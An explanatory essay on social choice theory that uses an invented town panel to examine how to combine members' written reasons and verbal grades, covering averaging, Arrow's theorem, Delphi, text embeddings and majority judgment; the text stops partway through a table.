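# Combining a Group's Reasons into One Position

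## What has to be combined, and why an average will not do it

Social choice theory is the study of procedures for turning the views of a group's members into one decision, ranking or judgment. It began in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists work on it today. Most of its classical results start from votes or rankings. *A qualitative decision-making approach overlapping argumentation and social choice* points out that a ranking does not include the rationale behind it.

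People mostly explain what they want in sentences. One resident writes that a traffic scheme would let children walk to school without breathing fumes, and another writes that it would put the chemist out of business by Christmas. Each of these is a reason, meaning a consideration that a member gives for or against a verdict. A verdict is a member's or the whole group's answer to the question the group has to decide. Combining reasons into one position is harder than counting votes, and a tempting shortcut is to turn the sentences into numbers first. Each member rates each option from 1 to 5, or a clerk reads the answers and supplies the ratings, and the ratings are then averaged.

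### What an average presupposes

The mean makes sense only for certain kinds of numbers. The standard terms for these kinds come from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order of the values means anything. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 15 is the same size as the step from 20 to 25.

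*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses length to explain Stevens's test for whether a statistic suits a scale. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which the surveyor used. For an ordinal scale, every recoding that keeps the order is legitimate. The median, the middle value when the values are in order, keeps its place under any such recoding, but the mean can shift.

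A small case shows how much can hang on this. Three people grade two plans for a park with the words "poor", "acceptable" and "excellent". Plan X gets one "excellent" and two "poor"; plan Y gets three times "acceptable". If the clerk codes the words as 1, 2 and 3, plan Y wins with a mean of 2 against 1.67. If the clerk codes them as 1, 2 and 5, plan X wins with 2.33 against 2. Both codings respect the order of the words, and nothing in the words favours one coding over the other. The clerk has decided the matter. (The median grade is "poor" for X and "acceptable" for Y under either coding.)

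Averaging also assumes that a point stands for the same amount in each person's ratings, and better numbers from each person do not remove this assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a true interval scale. Ana gives X a 6 and Y a 4, Ben gives X a 3 and Y a 4, and X wins by 9 points to 8. But if one of Ben's points stands for three times as much as one of Ana's, his ratings in her units are 9 and 12, and Y wins by 16 to 15. Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, distinguishes level comparisons, such as "Ana is at least as well off under X as Ben is under Y", from unit comparisons, which set the size of Ana's gain from a change against the size of Ben's. Adding people's ratings requires unit comparisons but not a common zero, because a constant added to all of Ben's ratings raises both options' totals equally.

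Sentences have no units or fixed intervals. "The chemist would be gone by Christmas" expresses a strong worry, but it doesn't show how many points of clean air would make up for that worry, or whether the writer's worry is as strong as someone else's. A clerk who writes "4" beside the sentence adds information that the writer never gave.

Not all statisticians accept Stevens's rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply his categories today ignore the classical criticisms of them and several decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists average ordinal data all the time, often with fruitful results, and that a ban would probably do no good, though the error grows as the steps on the scale become more unequal. This is a fair defence of averaging in research, where a later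 experiment can expose a bad result, but a weaker one when a group is deciding what to do, because there may be no later measurement to show that the average was wrong.

### Verdict, reasons, text

How much of its members' reasoning a group must preserve depends on what it has to produce. An expert panel may only need a verdict, as when a ministry asks whether a technology is safe and acts on the panel's vote. Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to trust such a vote. As List states it, if members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Both assumptions are strong. If everyone on the panel follows the same two opinion leaders, for example, the panel is about as reliable as two people.

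There is also a political case for agreeing only on the verdict. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a "minimal liberal" account on which a group should decide what to do and leave the reasons private, because agreement on reasons is often unnecessary, often unattainable and sometimes offensive. For example, an atheist who would gladly vote to protect a wild habitat may object if the official reason is respect for God's creation.

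A court usually has to give supporting reasons with its verdict, because the losing side wants to know why it lost and judges in later cases have to apply the reasoning. This is close to what List calls the "comprehensive deliberative" account, on which the group also decides its reasons in public, and the reasons and verdict have to fit together. Expert panels also have more need to give reasons when their client needs to know when to reopen the question. For example, if a panel's advice rests on emissions being above a stated threshold, the ministry knows what to keep measuring.

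A citizens' assembly, a group of residents whom a government convenes for advice, normally ends by producing a document. It needs a composite, a text that presents the members' reasons as one group position. A chair, a drafting committee or, in some recent work, a language model writes this text. A group can agree on a verdict but not on a text that explains it. In one of List's examples, a legislature agrees unanimously to protect a habitat, but a majority rejects each proposed statement of its reasons.

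Theorists were slow to study texts as something a group might choose. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) explains part of the difficulty, which is that classical theory assumes a fixed list of options. In the British referendum of 2016, for example, voters could not choose an arrangement between staying in the European Union and a clean break, even if many would have preferred one. The possible texts on a question don't form a fixed list. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (2025) instead assumes an infinite stock of possible paragraphs, from which a rule selects a set based on the members' proposals and votes. The model ignores the order of the paragraphs, which keeps the mathematics manageable but loses much of what makes a text an argument, since "although" and "therefore" depend on what came before. In 2026, *Social Choice with Text*, by Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues,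 still presented the use of text-processing in collective decisions as a new research agenda.

### The street panel

In an invented case, a town asks nine residents whether to close its high street to cars. After talking, they agree that the town should close the street if and only if the air would become markedly cleaner (A) and the shops would survive (T, for trade). But they disagree about whether A and T are true.

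| Members | A: markedly cleaner air? | T: shops survive? | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 7, 8, 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Each member's verdict in the table follows from that member's own views on A and T and the standard that all nine share. Yet two thirds of the panel accept each reason while two thirds reject the closure, so a vote on the reasons supports the closure and a vote on the verdict rejects it. List describes a university committee with the same problem in a tenure case, where the reasons concern teaching and research instead of air and trade.

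The panel's written answers would also be messier than the table. Member 4 may have written three sentences about the school crossing and one about the butcher, whose customers park outside his door. To enter "Yes" under A and "No" under T, somebody had to decide that the sentences about the crossing were about air and not safety.

### Profiles, rules and cycles

In social choice theory, a profile is a list of the members' inputs, one for each member, and an aggregation rule assigns a group output to every possible profile. List stresses that such a rule is a table of inputs and outputs, with no instructions for cases outside the table. Nine people answering yes or no can produce 512 profiles. If the output for each profile can be yes, no or a tie, there are 3^512 possible rules, a number with 245 digits.

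In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, four conditions exclude every rule except majority rule. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes, treat the members alike, and treat the options alike. Finally, if some members switch towards an option, the result must not move away from it, and a tie must break in its favour.

The trouble starts when there are three options. Suppose the town adds a compromise, closing the street only at weekends, and three residents rank the options as follows.

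| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Close | Weekends | Open |
| Resident 2 | Weekends | Open | Close |
| Resident 3 | Open | Close | Weekends |

Resident 3's ranking may look odd, but a weekend closure brings the barriers and the confusion without much benefit to the air. Residents 1 and 3 prefer full closure to weekend closure. Residents 1 and 2 prefer weekend closure to leaving the street open. Residents 2 and 3 prefer leaving it open to full closure. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785.

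A chair who knows the rankings can exploit the cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between closing and weekends, closing wins and then loses to leaving the street open. If it is between weekends and open, weekends wins and then loses to closing. If it is between open and closing, open wins and then loses to the weekend plan. List reports that, for three options, about 8.8 per cent of all possible combinations of rankings produce cycles as the group becomes large. Real opinions are not spread evenly over the possible combinations, though, and even small systematic departures from an even spread can make cycles much rarer.

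### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of five conditions that each look modest. The table lists the conditions in the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). For each condition, it also gives a rule that becomes available if one gives up that condition and keeps the other four.

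| Condition | In plain words | What giving it up allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the members have | Pairwise majority voting, for an odd number of members whose rankings fit along one line |
| Social ordering | The output is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | A ranking laid down in advance, whatever the members think |
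| Non-dictatorship | There is no member whose every strict preference becomes the group's | Copying one member's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x against y | The Borda count |

Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options (and at least two members) no rule meets all five.

Independence is the hardest of the conditions to grasp and the one that everyday rules most often break. The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each ranking, so with four options, first place earns 4 points and last place earns 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters. One ranks the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 and A wins, although no one has changed their mind about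 A against B. A theorist might want the condition because breaking it let the first voter make A win by misreporting their ranking. The condition also has critics. A voter's opinion of a third candidate who is on the ballot hardly seems irrelevant, and Arrow's own defence of the condition was thin.

Giving up unrestricted domain has some appeal, because majority voting can avoid cycles if preferences are restricted. Suppose the options lie on a line from open through weekends to closed, and each member has a favourite point and likes the others less the further they are from it. Then, with an odd number of voters, majority voting cannot cycle, and the middle member's favourite wins. Only Resident 3 breaks this pattern, by ranking weekends last. Discussion might bring a group closer to the pattern by getting members to see the options along the same line. List describes the evidence from deliberative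 opinion polls as consistent with this possibility, but says more work is needed.

The other way out is to let members submit more than a ranking. Arrow refused this because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility holds even if members submit interval-scale numbers, as long as one person's numbers cannot be compared with another's. If levels of utility are comparable, a group can rank options by how the worst-off member fares, and if units are comparable, it can rank them by total utility. Members can also grade options with ordered words such as "good". Ranking options by their median grade meets all five conditions, restated for grades, though a closely related impossibility returns if members may differ widely in what they call "good". A written reason contains far more than a ranking does, so Arrow's theorem does not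 by itself rule out a fair way of combining such reasons. But the extra content helps only as far as somebody can compare it between members, and the average failed because it lacked that comparability.

The work has a natural order. Someone first collects the members' reasons and decides which are the same. The group then needs a way to compare grades from different people and to weigh reasons of different kinds. It has to fit the reasons to a verdict, decide what to make of members who agree on the verdict for different reasons, and deal with conflicting arguments. An intermediary (a person, committee or program) then writes one or more composite drafts, the group or a rule determines which one to use, and someone checks whether the chosen text is fair to the people whose reasons went into it.

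## Collecting reasons and deciding which are the same

### Three ways to ask

The town could give each of the nine members of the street panel a blank sheet and ask them to write whatever they think bears on the closure. Free text keeps the members' own words, including conditions such as "fine by me if the chemist gets a loading bay". It can also turn up matters the organisers hadn't thought of. But it is hard to interpret what members leave out. If Member 7 doesn't mention the air, she may not care about it, or she may have thought it too obvious to write down, and the two cases look the same in a count of the answers.

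An organiser can instead hand out a list of considerations for everyone to rate. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes a popular version in which members divide 100 points among an organisation's objectives. Everyone responds to the same items, so a low rating for cleaner air is more informative than no mention of it. But members can't rate a worry that the organiser left off the list, and the way the list groups items may affect the result. A member might give 20 points each to "cleaner air" and "children's health" when they are listed separately, but only 25 to the two combined. Hornback, Guttman and colleagues (1974), in *Studies in Environment Volume II*, point to another problem, citing Peter Henriot's warning that well-educated and well-organised people find it easier to argue in numbers than the poor do.

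On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, members write statements and vote on statements by others. This keeps the members' wording and produces counts without a clerk. But a vote doesn't show the voter's reason. Someone who agrees that "the shops can't take another bad summer" may be thinking of jobs, or of having somewhere to buy bread. Members also seldom vote on every statement. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) points out that these systems therefore need a way to estimate the missing votes.

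Organisers can mix the formats. In the surveys for *Generative Social Choice*, participants first wrote their opinions freely and then rated statements that a language model had written. The ratings are easy to compare, and readers can check the free text to see what a rating meant.

### From words to ratings at RAND

A 1971 experiment used a procedure called Delphi to turn a group's words into ratings. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed Delphi in the 1950s to pool expert opinion. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Norman Dalkey of RAND first tested it on factual questions whose answers he could look up, such as how many votes John F. Kennedy won in Texas in 1960. More often than not, the second round brought the group closer to the right answer.

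Nobody can look up how much privacy matters to a good life. Dalkey suggested assuming that a group is trying to estimate some "correct" value judgment, and then testing the predictions that follow. If the assumption holds, members' answers should not be spread evenly over the scale or pile up at both ends, they should move closer together after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar answers.

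Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, had two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, draw up categories of the values they thought mattered in higher education and for a good quality of life. The students then rated the categories. The ratings were generally single-peaked and roughly bell-shaped, and correlations were high both between the groups and between different rating methods. The number of changes between rounds and the fall in the standard deviation (a measure of spread) were comparable to those for factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi is appropriate for values as well as facts.

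The comparison between value judgments and factual questions is a loose one. Dalkey and Rourke themselves noted that performance on factual questions varies greatly with the type of question, and that earlier studies had not clearly shown which factual questions to compare with value judgments.

Convergence also doesn't show why people changed their answers. Suppose five students rate the importance of privacy at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. After seeing that the median is 50, they change their ratings to 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The standard deviation falls from 20 to about 7. The students with the highest and lowest ratings may have reconsidered, or they may have disliked standing out, and the numbers would be the same either way. With the Kennedy question, Dalkey could at least check whether the group had moved closer to the truth.

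Passing Dalkey's three tests also does little to show that a correct answer exists. Two groups of students at the same university in 1971 would probably have given similar, bell-shaped ratings to a fashion such as flared trousers, and converged on those too. Convergence may also depend on how the question is worded. Dalkey had mentioned some evidence that people converge very little when they report their personal feelings, but a student who rates what is important to "the quality of life" may be estimating what people in general need, which is closer to a factual question.

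Sorting words into categories can also hide disagreement. One of the thirteen quality-of-life categories that Hornback and colleagues list from the experiment is "individuality, conformity, spontaneity". A student who wants to stand apart and a student who wants to fit in could both rate it highly. Their ratings would raise the measured agreement, and no later analysis of the ratings could reveal that the students disagreed.

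Three years later, RAND published a much harsher assessment of Delphi. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called the conventional procedure unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised against using it until experiments had established a sound basis for it, except perhaps as an informal exercise. For value questions, the 1971 results support the claim that similar people can produce stable ratings of categories, but they don't show that the ratings preserve what people meant.

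### Who draws up the categories

Hornback and colleagues also tried to define the quality of life, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and produced a very different list. Its factors fall into economic, social, political, health, physical environment and natural environment sectors. They left out love, fear and ambition because they did not expect anyone to find measures of them that would serve public policy. The students had a category for "love, caring, affection" but none for health or the natural environment. "The river stinks" would fit easily into the agency's list but has no obvious place in the students'.

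Each list suits its makers. An agency wants categories it can measure and act on, and students don't have that restriction. But a clerk who sorted the same thousand letters with each list would give two different accounts of what the public thinks. Hornback and colleagues complained that quality-of-life researchers paid little attention to one another's lists and agreed only to a limited extent on what belonged in them.

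The town can similarly choose to fix the categories in advance, such as air and trade, which makes the results easy to use but pushes unexpected answers into "other". Or a clerk can read the answers first and build the categories from them, which fits the answers better but lets the clerk's own expectations influence the categories more. Either way, the town can show members how it categorized their sentences and ask whether that is what they meant.

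The usual check on sorting is to have two people separately sort the same sample of answers, using a handbook that defines each category and gives examples, and then compare their results. If they disagree a lot, they discuss the hard cases, revise the handbook and try again on a fresh sample.

The raw percentage of agreement can overstate how consistently people sort reasons, because some agreement happens by chance. If two clerks sort the same 50 sentences about the school crossing, and each files 40 under "safety" and 10 under "air", they might agree on 40 sentences, or 80 per cent. But two clerks who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would still agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement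 beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the 15 sentences that at least one clerk filed under "air", both clerks filed only five there.

A high kappa would show that the clerks read the handbook the same way, but not that the handbook is right. If the rule is to file every mention of children's health under "air", they can agree perfectly and still misreport a mother who was worried about traffic.

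### Counting people and counting mentions

Suppose the members of the street panel had written down their concerns before they met. Four wrote "cleaner air", three wrote "children's health" and five wrote "shops lose trade", with some members naming more than one concern. Trade leads with 5 mentions if the clerk counts the three concerns separately. If the clerk treats air and health as the same concern, that concern leads with 7 mentions, though fewer than 7 people may have made them, because some members may have written both.

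| Members who wrote both "air" and "health" | Mentions of air or health | People who mention either | Against 5 people for trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | Trade leads |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | Tie |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Air and health lead |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | Air and health lead |

Counting people rather than mentions stops fluent members from gaining influence by repeating themselves. A member who writes "cleaner air", "fewer fumes" and "less soot" would add three to a count of mentions but only one to a count of people. Counting people therefore fits the condition in May's theorem that a rule should treat members alike. However, the clerk has to know who wrote what, so if the town collected anonymous slips with one concern on each, it may only be able to count mentions.

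A better argument than convenience for counting mentions is that one member may have two separate reasons in the same category. A member who writes both "cleaner air" and "children's health" may mean by the second that her son would cycle to school. That reason would still hold if the air turned out no cleaner, but a count of people in a merged category would include her only once. If she wants clean air only because it protects her son's lungs, however, the air is a means to his health, and two mentions count one consideration twice.

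The clerk can't distinguish these cases by the words "children's health" alone, but can ask, "If the air didn't get any cleaner, would you still give this as a reason?" If the answer is yes, the clerk should keep the two reasons separate.

Counting people is the better default for describing what the group thinks, because the number of mentions depends heavily on how long each person's answer is. Mentions are worth keeping as a record of how many separate grounds the group has. The clerk should also keep the original categories beneath any merged one, with the number of people in each and in both, so that a reader who disagrees with the merger can undo it. Neither count measures how much a concern matters, since five people may mention trade as a minor nuisance.

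### How many reasons a panel can read

A small panel could skip most of this sorting if every member read every answer. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues tested how many written reasons people can take in before they feel overloaded or lose interest. They recruited 252 people online and gave each ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Participants answered, gave a reason, and then read other people's answers and reasons before deciding whether to revise their own.

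Belton and colleagues simulated groups of 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 using answers they had collected from 30 people beforehand, so each participant read between 6 and 18 other answers to each question. Two thirds of these always disagreed with the participant. In the low-diversity groups, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words, while in the high-diversity groups, each side had three different arguments.

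Group size had no clear effect on how demanding people found the task. The median score on a standard workload questionnaire was 53 out of 100, about the same as other studies have found for computer work and video games. More than 80 per cent of participants rated their enjoyment above the middle of the scale, whatever the size of the group. Belton and colleagues reported no evidence of overload in groups of up to 19.

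The reading times give some reason for caution, because people who skim may not feel overloaded. In the low-diversity groups, people tended to take longer as the groups grew. In the high-diversity groups, the average time rose to about 58 minutes in groups of 13, then fell to 47 minutes in groups of 19, although there was 50% more to read. Over the ten questions, that allows at most 29 seconds per answer in the groups of 13 and 16 seconds in the groups of 19. The times varied widely between individuals, but Belton and colleagues suspect that people had switched to a simpler way of reading.

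The largest groups also contained fewer reasons than their size suggests. Each question had three arguments on each side, so a participant in a high-diversity group of 19 read 18 answers but at most six different arguments. If panel members each wrote a paragraph about their own street, they would have much more to absorb. Forecasts also differ from values because a reader can dismiss a bad forecast as a mistake. For panels of 100 or more, Belton and colleagues suggest reducing the number of reasons each member reads while keeping as much of the argument as possible. Doing so would require someone to sort the reasons.

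### Sorting by computer

A computer can do a first sort of thousands of answers using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. A program can then group answers whose embeddings are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

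These models pick up the wrong kind of similarity. Blair and colleagues distinguish semantic similarity, where two texts share a topic or wording, from preferential similarity, where the same person would endorse both. In one of their examples, the original text argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A second text copies the original almost word for word but reverses both claims. A third defends secular law in different words. A standard model gave the reversed copy a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave the text that agreed with the original only 0.82.

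Blair and colleagues explain the error by splitting each embedding into a part that reflects the writer's stance and a part that reflects wording and style. Take an original text a, a text p that agrees with it and a text n that disagrees. The difference in cosine similarity is then

s(a, p) − s(a, n) = (difference due to stance) + (difference due to wording).

The program ranks the texts correctly if the sum is positive. In real debates the two terms often have the same sign, because people who agree tend to use the same words. The program can therefore rank the texts correctly by relying on their wording. When the terms conflict, cosine similarity gives them equal weight, so a large difference in wording can outweigh the other term.

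To find out how often this happens, Blair and colleagues used 11 datasets with 1,462 participants from Polis, Remesh and the surveys for *Generative Social Choice*. They took a participant's text and two statements the participant had rated differently, and checked whether the model placed the preferred statement closer to the text. They also had a language model rewrite participants' texts into 875 hard cases like the one about religion. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right on either test. They then retrained the models on invented hard cases about other issues, to make them rely less on wording.

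| Model | Real statements, before | Real statements, after | Hard cases, before | Hard cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Before retraining, two of the four models chose the wrong text in more than 90% of the hard cases. Retraining helped all four, but those two still did worse than chance on the hard cases, and the gains on real statements were small.

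Votes on the topic itself helped more. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to learn which directions on its map mattered for each debate. Accuracy rose to 77.6 per cent on real statements and 81.1 per cent on the hard cases. About 50 comparisons from the debate were enough to match the retrained model. A town that collects free text therefore has good reason to ask residents to vote on a few statements too. The program still gets more than one in five comparisons wrong on real statements, and Blair and colleagues say that nobody should base binding decisions on it.

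Even a perfect map of preferences would not show which reasons are the same. If mostly the same residents endorse "the air would be cleaner" and "the evenings would be quieter", the map would place the two statements side by side, although fumes and noise are different reasons for closing the street. A map of topics would separate fumes from noise but might put "the shops will lose trade" next to "the shops won't lose trade". A clerk can use both maps to find answers that may belong together, but still has to read them before merging any.

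## Combining verbal grades from different people

Sorting the answers shows which reasons the members raised, but the town may also want to know how good they think each option is. The simplest way to find out is to ask each member for a verbal grade, a word chosen from an ordered list. Suppose the nine members of the street panel grade two designs for the square at the end of the high street as "poor", "acceptable" or "excellent". Plan X is a fountain, which four members call excellent and five call poor. Plan Y is a lawn with benches, which all nine call acceptable. As with the two park plans, which design has the higher mean depends on the numbers the clerk assigns to the words.

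| Codes for poor, acceptable, excellent | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.89 | 2.00 | Y |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 2.00 | X |

Four members grade the fountain one step above the lawn, and five grade it one step below. The fountain therefore has the higher mean whenever the step from "acceptable" to "excellent" is more than 1.25 times the step from "poor" to "acceptable". The lawn has the higher median under both codings, because the middle of the nine grades is "poor" for the fountain and "acceptable" for the lawn.

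### How majority judgment works

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) developed majority judgment, a voting method based on the median. Every member grades every option using the same list of words. For each option, the clerk puts the grades in order and takes the middle one, called the majority-grade. If the number of members is even, the clerk takes the lower of the two middle grades.

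Taking the lower of the two middle grades favours options that people agree about. Suppose only four members turn up. Two call the fountain excellent, two call it poor, and all four call the lawn acceptable. The fountain's middle grades are "excellent" and "poor". Taking the lower one ranks the fountain behind the lawn, which nobody dislikes, whereas taking the higher one would rank it ahead.

Ties are common when the list of grades is short. To break one, the clerk removes one copy of the majority-grade from each option, finds the middle grade of those left, and repeats this until the two options' middle grades differ. Suppose all nine members grade two more designs. Plan V gets four "excellent", two "acceptable" and three "poor", and plan W gets two "excellent", five "acceptable" and two "poor".

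| Round | Grades left for each plan | Middle grade of V | Middle grade of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 2 | 8 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 3 | 7 | excellent | acceptable |

Plan V wins in the third round. Two options stay tied to the end only if they received exactly the same set of grades.

Exaggeration also affects the median less than the mean. If the panel's grade for a plan is "acceptable" and a member has already called it poor, she can't lower the panel's grade by choosing a harsher word. Balinski and Laraki measure this by adding the number of members who could raise an option's final grade to the number who could lower it, and taking the worst case. For nine members, the total is 18 under the mean and 10 under the median. Members who care about which option wins can still sometimes grade tactically. A member who prefers the lawn while the fountain is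 ahead may be able to lower the fountain's majority-grade or raise the lawn's, but never both.

### The escape from Arrow's theorem

Balinski and Laraki think that Arrow's impossibility comes from asking members for rankings. Ranking options by their median grade meets his conditions, restated for grades, even with the tie-break. The tie-break depends only on the grades of the two tied options, and it can't produce a cycle because it compares their successive middle grades in order, as a dictionary compares letters.

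Two of their theorems show what this escape depends on. The first amounts to Stevens's test for an ordinal scale shared by all the members. If all the members switch from words to French school marks, for example, the final grade should switch in the same way. Only rules that always take the grade at a fixed position, such as the highest, the third highest or the median, pass this test.

The second theorem assumes that each member has a private scale, so one person's "acceptable" might be another's "poor". The group's comparison of two options should then stay the same however each member's grades are separately recoded. Balinski and Laraki show that no rule of the kind they consider meets this requirement, and they present the result as another form of Arrow's theorem. They conclude that a group needs a common language of grades to reach a meaningful result.

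Balinski and Laraki ran their main experiment in June 2006 at a wine competition in the Bordeaux region, with 1,247 wines and 60 judges, mostly in juries of five. The judges normally award points for 14 attributes of each wine and the organisers add them up, although Balinski and Laraki say there is strong evidence that judges decide on the overall grade first and then choose points to match. In the experiment, the judges described each wine as excellent, very good, good, average or mediocre. In a preliminary evaluation, J. Blouin found that the majority-grade distinguished the wines correctly and seemed to suit the competition better than the old system. But he recommended a longer scale, because 97 per cent of the grades fell on only three of the five words.

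This evidence is thin, because Blouin had co-written a wine guide that had just described the method, and "correctly" meant in line with the traditional aims of wine competitions. More importantly, the evaluation offers no evidence on whether two judges who wrote "good" meant the same thing. Balinski and Laraki also tried the method at the 2007 French presidential election. Such a trial can show that voters can use the ballot, but not whether two voters who chose the same grade meant the same thing by it, since their marks look the same either way.

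### When "acceptable" means different things

In *Grading in Groups*, the philosopher Michael Morreau gives an example of graders who set different thresholds for the same grade. Two job candidates, Jack and Jill, have each taken two tests. Mr Easy marked one test and gives a B for anything from 60 per cent. Ms Measly marked the other, requires at least 85 per cent for a B, and may give a D for a score as high as 65.

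| | Mr Easy's test | Ms Measly's test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, grade B | 88%, grade B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, grade B | 64%, grade D | 76.5% |

An employer who sees only the grades will choose Jack, because he has two Bs and Jill has a B and a D. If the two markers compared their scores, they might well choose Jill.

Morreau calls a grading rule sound if it can never mislead in this way. He assumes that each grade reflects a finer private estimate, such as a percentage, and that there is an accepted way to combine these estimates, such as averaging. A rule is sound if its ranking agrees with the combined estimates in every case consistent with the grades and what the clerk knows about the graders' thresholds.

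Sound rules exist, but his example is narrow. Two graders share the same thresholds, 20 points apart, and may award only A, C or F. The clerk combines an A and a C into a B, an A and an F into a C, and a C and an F into a D. The average of the two exact scores always falls within the band for the combined grade, so the rule gives the same result as grading the average score.

At the other extreme, the clerk knows nothing about anyone's thresholds. One member might call the lawn excellent and the fountain acceptable, while a stricter member with the same opinions calls them acceptable and poor. The clerk can tell only that each member ranks the lawn above the fountain, and so has only rankings to combine. Morreau uses Arrow's theorem to prove that, with three or more options, no grading rule that meets versions of Arrow's other conditions is sound here. The result covers every method that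 combines the private estimates and compares any two options using only the estimates for those two.

Most groups are somewhere in between, and Morreau and his opponents disagree about how much shared meaning to expect in them. He reports that Balinski and Laraki expect media coverage, campaign material and debates to teach voters what the grades mean. Morreau doubts it, because all of these use ordinary language, which is as vague as the grades. Expert panels do better because they discuss difficult cases, work through standard examples and meet to align their grading. Nobody could train a whole electorate this way, and many voters would resent being told that their "excellent" should have been a "good".

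The street panel is closer to a jury than to an electorate. Its nine members could grade a few squares in other towns and compare results before grading the designs for their own. They could also agree to a correction that survey researchers use. Everyone grades the same short invented cases, and the researcher adjusts each person's other answers for how strictly or leniently they graded those cases. Morreau regards such a correction as tampering if officials apply it to ballots after an election, but a small group can consent to it beforehand.

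Written reasons help here too. Morreau points out that it is hard to tell a disagreement about how good something is from a disagreement about what "good" means. If Member 8 calls the fountain poor but adds "I could live with it", her comment gives the clerk a reason to ask whether she meant "acceptable", which the grade alone would not have done.

Morreau (2020), in *Supergrading*, describes a method that accepts grades in different "languages" and can separate more items when the graders' standards differ. For example, if a strict and a lenient inspector can each only pass or fail a restaurant, the restaurants fall into three ranks: passed by both, passed only by the lenient one, and failed by both. Two inspectors with identical standards who agreed about the food would produce only two ranks. This works because both inspectors are judging the same quality. On the street panel, however,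 a low grade for the fountain may come from a strict grader or from someone who wants a different kind of square.

### Strong objections, majorities and latecomers

Suppose the panel grades with five words, with "good" above "acceptable" and "terrible" below "poor". Five members call a skate ramp good and four call it terrible, while all nine call a flower bed acceptable. The ramp wins because its majority-grade is "good" and the flower bed's is "acceptable". The ramp's majority-grade would still be "good" if the four had called it acceptable, so the strength of their objection doesn't affect the grade.

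Balinski and Laraki have two answers. One comes from the English scientist Francis Galton, who recommended the middle estimate in 1907 because he did not want to give "power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Under the mean, the members with the most extreme grades affect the result most, and the clerk can't tell a sincere "terrible" from a tactical one. This is a good reason to be careful with extreme grades, but applying it here means treating the four objectors as cranks when they may simply live next to the ramp.

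Their other answer is a theorem about welfare. If each member is unhappy in proportion to the distance between her grade and the final grade, and all members measure distance in the same way, the median minimises total unhappiness, however unequal the steps between the words. If the clerk moved the ramp's grade down from "good" to "terrible", five members would each lose as much as each of the other four gained. But the theorem measures only unhappiness about the grade, and the four objectors are unhappy about the noise.

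Majority judgment can also reject the option most people prefer. Suppose one person grades the fountain excellent and the lawn good, a second grades them acceptable and poor, and a third grades them poor and good. Two of the three prefer the fountain, but its median grade is "acceptable" and the lawn's is "good". May's theorem singles out majority rule for two options only when the sole inputs are votes for one or the other, so this result doesn't contradict it. According to Hackage's *Majority Judgment*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, Balinski and Laraki reply that majority rule easily goes wrong even with two candidates. A majority vote counts weak and strong preferences the same.

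A stranger problem appears when people join late. Suppose four members call the fountain good, five call it poor, and all nine call the lawn acceptable, so the lawn is ahead. Two more residents then join, and both call the lawn excellent and the fountain good.

| | Fountain | Lawn | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
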